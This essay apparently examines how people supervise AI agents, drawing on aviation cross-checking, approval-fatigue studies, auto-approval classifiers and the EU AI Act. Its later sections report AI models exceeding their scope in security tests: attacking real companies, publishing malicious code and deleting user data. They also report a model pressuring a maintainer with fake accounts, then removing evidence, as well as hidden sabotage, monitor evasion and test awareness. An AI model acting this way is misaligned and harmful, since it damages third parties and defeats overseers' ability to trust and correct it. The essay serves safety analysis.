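The second pilot also catches the first one's mistakes. In the A350 experiment, one pilot who was handling a medical emergency alone while the other was away chose the wrong diversion airport. The crew corrected the error only after the other pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace this cross-checking for all tasks.

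A simple model from reliability engineering shows how much a second check is worth. Let *p* be the chance that each checker misses an error, and let *β* be the share of those misses that have a cause common to both. The chance that both miss it is:

((1 − *β*) × *p*)² + *β* × *p*

If each pilot misses one error in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both miss one in 10,000. If a tenth of their misses have a common cause, such as a misleading display, both miss about 11 in 10,000. If all their misses have a common cause, the second check adds nothing. A pilot who checks their own work is closer to this last case, because whatever caused the mistake may also hide it. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) make the same point about self-checking in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, a companion study of flights with only one pilot aboard.

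The second pilot also notices when the first is unwell. In an older simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues concluded that no available instrument could match a human colleague at this. The companion study gives American accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely each time. Charter and similar flights had 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot.

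The final report concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which does not prove that flying with one pilot in cruise would be dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to add, so the study could not assess how well those would work. EASA said it had expected this result, and it now plans to develop and test the new cockpit technology in aircraft that still have two pilots. Airlines can then see whether a system detects a drowsy pilot while the second pilot is there to notice if it does not.

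European regulators want evidence before they remove one of two supervisors for part of a flight, while American driverless taxi companies already run dozens of cars per assistant without publishing how often those cars need help. The difference is partly justified, because a taxi carries only a few people and can usually stop, and its assistant does not have to keep watch. But the same standard of evidence would be useful on the road, because without the companies' figures no one can check whether they have enough assistants.

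The same calculation may eventually matter to airlines. One proposal in the companion study would replace the second pilot with a ground operator who watches several flights and gives one of them full attention when needed. If bad weather closed a large airport, several of those flights might need the operator at the same time. Assigning a separate operator to each flight would avoid this, but Rutten and colleagues saw no advantage in that over keeping two pilots aboard.

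## How people supervise AI agents today

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges twice for delivery when it ships an order in two parcels. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The agent searches the shop's code, proposes a plan, edits several files, runs tests and reports that it has finished. The developer can supervise the agent at seven points, each with a rough counterpart in a car or an aircraft.

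| Point of supervision | What the developer does | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Describes the fault and what a correct bill looks like | A crew choosing the destination |
| Granting permissions | Lets the agent edit the shop's code but not the live customer database | A manufacturer limiting a car to certain roads |
| Reading the plan | Checks which files the agent proposes to change, and why | A crew checking the programmed route before departure |
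| Approving actions | Allows or refuses a command, such as one that deletes old test data | Germany's technical supervisor approving a manoeuvre |
| Watching | Follows the list of actions as the agent works | The pilot monitoring |
| Interrupting | Stops the agent and corrects it | A driver braking |
| Reviewing the result | Reads the changed code and the test results | An investigator reading a flight recorder |

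The comparison with a programmed route is the weakest, because a coding agent, unlike an autopilot in navigation mode, may depart from its plan as soon as a test fails or a file is missing. A developer who has approved the plan therefore still doesn't know exactly what the agent will do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent has to judge whether its steps are safe while pursuing their own goal.

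### Plans, tests and reading the code

Developers put most of their supervision effort into the beginning and end of an agent's task. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Nearly all used agents several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Some kept a file of standing instructions for the agent or a list of things it must never delete, while others left the settings alone. The developers also broke large jobs into small ones and went back and forth with the agent over the plan.

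They rarely watched the agent work. When they noticed a run going wrong, it was often from an indirect clue, such as the run taking unusually long. Correcting the agent midway was unreliable, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

When the agent had finished, several developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and one said that test results were easier to review than the code. But a test covers only what somebody thought to check. In the online shop, a test that checks whether an order in two parcels has one delivery charge could still pass if the fix had also stopped the shop charging for deliveries abroad. If the agent writes both the fix and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

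Developers also tended to trust the agent in areas they knew little about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit".

One developer, however, read and approved each line, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's knowledge of the code. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair for the small tasks these developers mostly delegated, but the interviews could not show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

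### A right answer from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes how a result can pass its check even when the work behind it is wrong. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex performed ordinary research tasks. They use cases from the laboratory to illustrate three practices, which they call auditing, monitoring and steering.

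Auditing means reconstructing an agent's actions after it has finished. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method was to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the test marked it correct. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

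Such an audit can take more time than the task is worth. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which take about half an hour to read.

Monitoring means checking the work while there is still time to correct it. For a task about how flies walk, the laboratory's lead researcher checked a graph of the left and right front legs rather than trying to follow everything the agent did. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, the agent is analysing the wrong thing. The check is useful because it depends on how flies walk, not on what the agent reports about its own work. It would still miss some errors. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from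 one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph would look almost the same.

People steer the agent before it starts. The team debated how much of the scientific method to write into the agent's instructions. Sparse instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, while with full ones the scientists did much of the thinking for it, which made success less impressive. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse version, but the full version cost more to run.

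These cases come from one laboratory and do not establish how often agents take such shortcuts, but they show what a supervisor needs to catch them. Passi and Singh argue that companies find it easier to add a pause button or a confirmation prompt than to give users a usable account of what the agent has done. A person can have the right switch but no clear sign of when to use it, as with the alarms on the 737 MAX.

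### How experienced users supervise

The largest body of usage data comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

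Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which new users approve each step and experienced ones let the agent run and intervene when something needs attention. The figures fit that interpretation but don't show that people interrupt at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). An interruption may therefore save time without preventing any harm. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up earlier.

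The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough for a developer to watch. But the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling slightly, and few developers will watch for that long.

People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among customers who had built their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was apparent in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. These figures rely on classifications by Claude, and Anthropic could not see any checks that customers made elsewhere.

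The agent itself may fill part of the gap. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. Like a car's takeover request, such a question is raised only if the system detects that it needs help.

### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts seem to offer the firmest control, because nothing happens until a person agrees. The difficulty is the number of them. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour, and a developer needs 20 seconds to read each one, consider its effects and decide:

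200 × 20 seconds = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

A developer who had to approve every action would fall seven minutes behind each hour, even with no other work, so either the agent would have to wait or the developer would have to read faster. If only one action in ten needed approval, reviewing them with the same care would take less than seven minutes per hour.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face too many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97 percent of permission prompts. This proves little by itself, since most of the requests are probably harmless, but the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests that they review plans more carefully. Developers see a plan once,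 before the work begins, and judge it while they are already thinking about the task.

Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on a coding exercise and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

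The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so an engineer guarding a company's customer database would probably do better. But the effect of long sessions is what one would expect from Mackworth's clock and the research on complacency. In ordinary use, as of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A company that relies on its staff to approve each action should first check their settings.

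### Letting software approve the routine actions

Anthropic responded mainly by handing most approvals to software. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature as a preview in March, and on 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the company's individual and team plans.

Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval, because these actions change nothing or are easy to reverse. Most other actions go to a second AI model, which compares each one with what the user asked for. This model sees the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a bad action. A fast check flags doubtful actions, and a slower check then examines them. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions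 go back to the user.

In the experiment with paid testers, the software blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the software had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the commands it missed. Instead, the two tended to miss the same commands, much as two pilots can be misled by the same display.

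The software also removes nearly all the interruptions. In an earlier trial on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. At that rate, it would wrongly block less than one action an hour in the example above.

Users give up a careful person's judgement in the cases where it would have made a difference. The earlier trial included 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the software let 17 percent of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In the cases it let through, the software had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not obviously permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that relying on the software is "arguably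 a regression" for someone who had been reviewing every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Limited data from real use favour automatic approval by software over manual approval. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic approval. However, users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work, and another AI model graded the harm.

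The developer Simon Willison accepts that automatic approval is better than constant confirmation, but notes that 11 percent of the dangerous actions would still have gone ahead. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against any of its three current models with automatic approval on. The testers had tuned those attacks against an older Claude model, so the result is weaker evidence of how the current models would hold up against an attacker who studies them.

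Some people supervise agents more closely when the stakes are higher. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four agents at once with automatic approval and checks on them when necessary. When the work affects other teams, he goes back to reviewing each item. This saves his attention for cases where a mistake would be hardest to fix, but it depends on him recognising those cases in advance.

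Mitchell and colleagues propose other ways to protect reviewers' attention. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together. If the 200 actions became ten batches that took two minutes each to review, the developer would need 20 minutes instead of 67. The actions would already have happened, so this suits only reversible work. Employers could also enforce breaks, rotate reviewers or plant known errors to see whether people catch them. Planted errors are especially useful because they measure the catch rate directly, unlike approval rates or interruptions. They are also a form of workplace surveillance, and staff may learn to look for the planted errors and little else.

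Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that developers will use people's approvals as evidence of success when they train the next model. If those people were tired, the training would reward plans that are easy to approve, whether or not they are good.

### Article 14 and the four conditions

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that depends on what the system is for. The category includes an agent that ranks job applicants, but normally not one that fixes an online shop's website.

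According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people assigned to oversee it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
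- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in policing and border control.

None of this applies yet, because an amendment postponed the original date of 2 August 2026 a few days before it arrived. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one had appeared, on quality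 management. Companies preparing for Article 14 therefore have no finished European standard for adequate oversight.

The philosopher Sarah Sterz and colleagues have proposed a stricter test, under which an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the test. The table compares these conditions with Article 14 and with a developer answering approval prompts.

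| Condition | Meaning | Closest duty in Article 14 | A developer answering prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can intervene to reduce the risk | Override and stop | Can refuse any action that triggers a prompt |
| Epistemic access | Knows enough to recognise the risk and deal with it | Understand limits, interpret output | Sees the command, but may not know what it will affect |
| Self-control | Is in charge of their own actions, and not exhausted, for example | Awareness of automation bias, in part | Becomes less attentive as the prompts mount up |
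| Fitting intentions | Wants to do the oversight properly | None in the list | Mainly wants the task finished |

Article 14 is strongest on power and knowledge, which a provider can build into a product. It does much less to help a person who is tired or in a hurry, since a warning about over-reliance doesn't shorten a queue of 200 prompts. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 journal article, argues that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause automation bias.

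Faas and colleagues asked groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had the power and expertise to correct grades, but too little time to use either well. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which an employer can't show just by naming a supervisor.

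The fourth condition depends partly on who checks the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer be someone who doesn't benefit when the work is approved. In the online shop, the developer with a deadline to fix the delivery fault could have the agent work on it, and a colleague without that deadline could review the change before it reaches customers.

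## Whether the assumptions hold for more capable AI agents

Even a reviewer with no deadline can judge only what the agent has left visible. Engineers made the seven assumptions behind supervision largely true for aircraft, and partly true for cars, by fixing the task and controlling the surroundings. Companies want AI agents mainly because these agents can take on new tasks in unprepared surroundings, so each assumption needs testing again.

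### Limits on open-ended work

The maker of a motorway driving system can list the relevant roads, speeds and weather because the car will only drive. An agent with access to a company's email, code and payment accounts can attempt any job those accounts allow. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all its actions and failures in advance, since developers design agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Testing an agent thoroughly also costs far more than testing a system that gives single answers, and most companies that use agents cannot afford it.

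A supervisor could try to set the limit by the length of the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours for public models on a newer, harder set of tasks. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year, so written limits that a company reviewed annually would be badly outdated by the next review.

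Nor is 27 hours a safe working limit, because the model fails half of such tasks. Suppose its chance of going wrong were the same in every hour of work. With a horizon of *h* hours, it would complete a task of *t* hours with probability:

0.5^(*t* / *h*)

An agent with a horizon of 27 hours would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Real failures may not follow this pattern, but a supervisor who has watched an agent finish a three-day job could easily be surprised when it fails at a half-hour one.

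More capable agents are less likely to fail at any given task, but greater capability also makes existing tests outdated and encourages people to give agents longer tasks. A company can avoid some of these problems by limiting what an agent can access instead of what it can do. A coding agent cannot damage a customer database it has no connection to, however capable it becomes. This works only if the barrier holds, and such barriers failed in several security tests in 2026.

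### Failures that look like finished work

An AI agent's failures can be harder to notice than those of an autopilot, which often disconnects when it fails, or a self-driving car, which usually leaves its lane when it steers badly. A failing agent may still produce a well-written report. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that made up nonexistent software tools or misreported what a real tool had returned, and these errors carried through later steps. They cite research in which efforts to improve models' reasoning made such fabrications more common.

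OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) gives an example of progress that does not make supervision easier. In simulated workplace tasks, the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A supervisor who receives a tidy result has no reason to check whether a file was missing, and so won't know to supply it. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced these omissions, so developers can correct this fault once they think to test for it.

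Some failures stay hidden for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of old test records in July 2026 showed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some relevant ones. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

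The same episode supports the best counterargument, that agents leave unusually complete records. Anthropic could reconstruct its models' actions one by one, months later. *Updates on AISI's work*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes Transect, a free tool that helps people follow an agent's work and check their reading of it against the transcript. An error can also show immediately when a result has an independent check, such as accounts that must balance. But records alone don't help the supervisor in time, and no human team could have read 9.2 million transcripts.

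### Fast actions and slow decisions

The time a driver has to respond depends on speed and distance, and the time a pilot has depends largely on altitude. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that direct supervision is impossible when autonomous systems act faster than people can react. This is about right for a person trying to follow each step of an agent's work, but a supervisor may still have time to prevent harm.

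In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 decided at around its 70th action to publish a malicious software package, and published it at around its 1,400th. The run had about 1,880 actions, and the runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so if the actions were evenly spaced, at least seven hours passed between the decision and publication. Anyone reading along during that time could have stopped it. After publication there was very little time to intervene, because 15 outside computers installed the package before the repository removed it within the hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to inspect them.

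More capable agents tend to finish each step faster and run for longer, which makes continuous watching less realistic. But many digital decisions can wait, unlike those of a car approaching a closed lane. Holding a code change overnight does little harm, and a payment can usually go out the next morning. Liu and Xu would let AI act alone on routine work, require human supervision of its proposals where the risk is moderate, and leave high-risk decisions to people. That arrangement works well when a delay costs only money, but much less well for an agent defending a network against an attack in progress.

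### Judging work beyond one's own skill

Regulators can expect a captain to know how to fly and a driver to know how to drive, but no such expectation applies to the user of an agent, who may have chosen it because they cannot do the job themselves. As Bainbridge argued about computers that outperform their operators, such a user can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a task with AI may never develop the skills needed to supervise the AI.

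A more capable agent can explain its work better, but the supervisor then relies on an explanation from the system under review. This reliance may matter because AI can be persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

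Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a slower form of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Among 3,160 people, eight weeks with this chatbot shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

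Gradual influence over months of ordinary work therefore seems less dangerous than a direct argument about one decision, and a supervisor invites such an argument by asking a blocked agent why it should be allowed to continue. Neither experiment tested this situation, however. The participants were not guarding anything, and they were giving opinions on policy, where no test result could counter a good argument. An engineer who can see a failed test may be much harder to persuade.

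Supervisors can also avoid the agent's argument by judging the action without the agent's explanation, as Anthropic's automatic approver does. Checking work is often easier than doing it. A manager who could not write a database query can still see that the query's total disagrees with last month's accounts. The assumption fails when the work is beyond the supervisor's ability and no such check exists, which is likely to happen more often as agents improve.

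### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

A stopped car may be in a dangerous place, but a paused agent does nothing further. Pausing it doesn't undo what it has already done, though. A company can restore an edited file from an earlier version. It can recover deleted records only if somebody kept a copy, and it can never take back private data that a stranger has read. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records, and stopping it afterward could not have reversed either action.

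Agents do not reliably undo their harmful actions either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed an attack in simulation and found that models that did not continue it typically did not undo their earlier actions against the victim.

An agent may also have no way to stop. In Anthropic's fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. A command that lets the agent give up and explain why would be an easy safeguard to add, although nobody has shown that it would have prevented this incident.

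Capability matters here mainly because companies let better agents send messages, spend money and change live systems. Still, software engineers have more control than road engineers over whether an action can be undone. They can give the agent a copy to work on and hold its outgoing messages until someone has looked at them.

### Many copies of one model

Airlines can rely on a second pilot partly because two people seldom make the same mistake at the same time. A company's thousand agents may all be copies of one model, so they could all make the same mistake. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model attacked the same real company in all four separate runs of an exercise.

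Different models can share faults too. Järviniemi and colleagues asked several models whether a real software developer was part of a simulated exercise, and collected the clearly invalid arguments the models gave for saying yes. Claude Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 used a similar mix of these arguments, although Mythos 5 used them more often overall.

This makes having one AI check another a weaker remedy. If half the misses in the two-pilot calculation had a common cause, both checkers would miss about one error in 200 instead of one in 10,000. Greater capability reduces the number of errors a model makes, but it does not make the remaining ones more independent of its checker's errors.

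Copies of a model given the same task do not all behave alike, and this chance variation provides some protection. Developers can also correct a fault in every copy at once, as Waymo does with its cars. But at a large company, a fault that appears in one run in a thousand could appear many times before anyone reports it.

### Misreading, recklessness and opposition

Aircraft certifiers never needed to state the seventh assumption, that the machine does not work against its supervisor. MCAS repeatedly undid the pilots' corrections, but it had no information about what they wanted, and it stopped when they cut the power to the trim motor. An AI agent reads its instructions, can reason about the people who gave them, and can look for another way to act when one is blocked.

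An agent can break a rule for different reasons. It may misread its instructions and treat a forbidden action as permitted. It may recklessly continue its assigned task despite signs that it is doing harm. Or it may deliberately oppose its supervisor, by hiding what it does or resisting correction in order to pursue some other aim. Clearer wording should correct a misreading, and a firm order may stop a reckless agent. Deliberate opposition would be much worse, because the supervisor could no longer trust the agent's reports or rely on it to obey.

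### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misconfiguration. None of the instructions specified which systems were in scope, and Anthropic had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards it builds into released models, as is usual in such tests.

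| Model | What it did | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and entered a real company's database | Disregarded strong evidence that its surroundings were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed the exercise included it |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
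| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort | Not yet examined in the same depth |

Anthropic at first described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. In September 2026 it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have inferred what a model believed from what the model wrote.

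Opus 4.7's attack comes closest to being a misunderstanding. When researchers replayed parts of its run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic still considered it reckless for the model to attack a company it had recognised as real without checking whether the attack was authorised.

The results for Mythos 5 were more worrying. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, they judged 79 percent of it to be a sign of a real system. But during the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only about 1 percent of its actions. In one replay, stronger evidence raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at around 45 percent.

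Direct statements worked better. When researchers inserted a line saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder to stay within scope stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. A clear order given at the start of a ten-hour task may therefore have less effect by the end.

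This pattern looks more like recklessness than opposition. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, no coordination between agents, and no goal beyond the assigned task. It also found reasons to distrust Mythos 5's answers. The model acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when researchers described their question as private, compared with 13 percent otherwise. When it admitted a small chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent.

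### The attack on a software maintainer

In the British case, by contrast, UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had also disabled some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models had a defined target, but Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told them to avoid the internet.

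UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, the activity began on 25 July, and there were 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

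In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

This time the agent used deception. The Record reports that once challenged, it removed evidence and called the malicious content accidental. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The deception bears on the seventh assumption, even though the fake accounts were meant to deceive the maintainer, not the institute's testers. The maintainer was an approver, whose job was to refuse bad code, and the agent tried to defeat that check.

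In October, Järviniemi and colleagues published UK AISI's investigation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on during its long task, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real, and then let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, although when asked directly it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

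The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". The model stopped in 22 of 25 runs, which 16 relevant facts had not made it do, but continued in the other three. Three failures are still too many for such a clear order. People would normally put such an order in their instructions to the agent, where the agent might be more likely to follow it.

The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. In 90 percent of its answers to direct questions, it cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant, but many real programmers have such files too. The invalid arguments always favoured carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They could not confirm this because they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, found no single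 root cause.

### Newer models and signs that they recognise tests

UK AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, to see how often they would attack outsiders.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Runs in which it wrote that its tools' results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
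| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5 in the original test. The improvement was smaller in Anthropic's own replication, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The two tests used different scenarios, so both results may be correct, but no single rate should be quoted as a model's tendency to misbehave.

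A model's suspicions can distort such results in either direction. If it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, it may attack more freely than it would in real life, which could inflate the figure for GPT-6 Astra. If it recognises that its own conduct is being tested, it may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 percent of runs, but the newer Claude models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement was real.

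OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

More realistic tests would help but are hard to build. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in a closed test environment had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic. A developer therefore cannot dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model wrote that nothing was real.

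### How far agents oppose their supervisors

There is less evidence that models deliberately oppose supervision than that they act recklessly. In tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, UK AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by two models. Researchers also gave models a history in which sabotage was already under way. In 65 percent of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning did not match the harmless account it gave of its work, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two earlier Claude models. So a model can hide sabotage once it has started. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested.

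Anthropic (2026) looked for serious misconduct in simulations with models from six developers. Because the researchers were trying to provoke it, their results show what can happen but not how often it does. The same publication describes a case that occurred outside testing, in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. As in the British incident, an agent put pressure on an approver who stood between it and its goal.

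Greater capability does not settle whether the assumptions hold. UK AISI found that every model in a separate analysis sometimes tried to cheat on its security tests, with no clear trend as models improved. It concluded that training methods matter a great deal. But an agent held back only by practical difficulties becomes more dangerous as its skills improve. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they mostly cited practical difficulties in their reasoning. The newer Claude models and two others mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

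The best defence of the seventh assumption is that these tests were very unlike ordinary work. People had told the models to break into something, and the usual safeguards were off. Willison thought the set-up made the behaviour in the British test unsurprising. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack, and found that its new live monitors reliably catch it. The automatic approver in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely.

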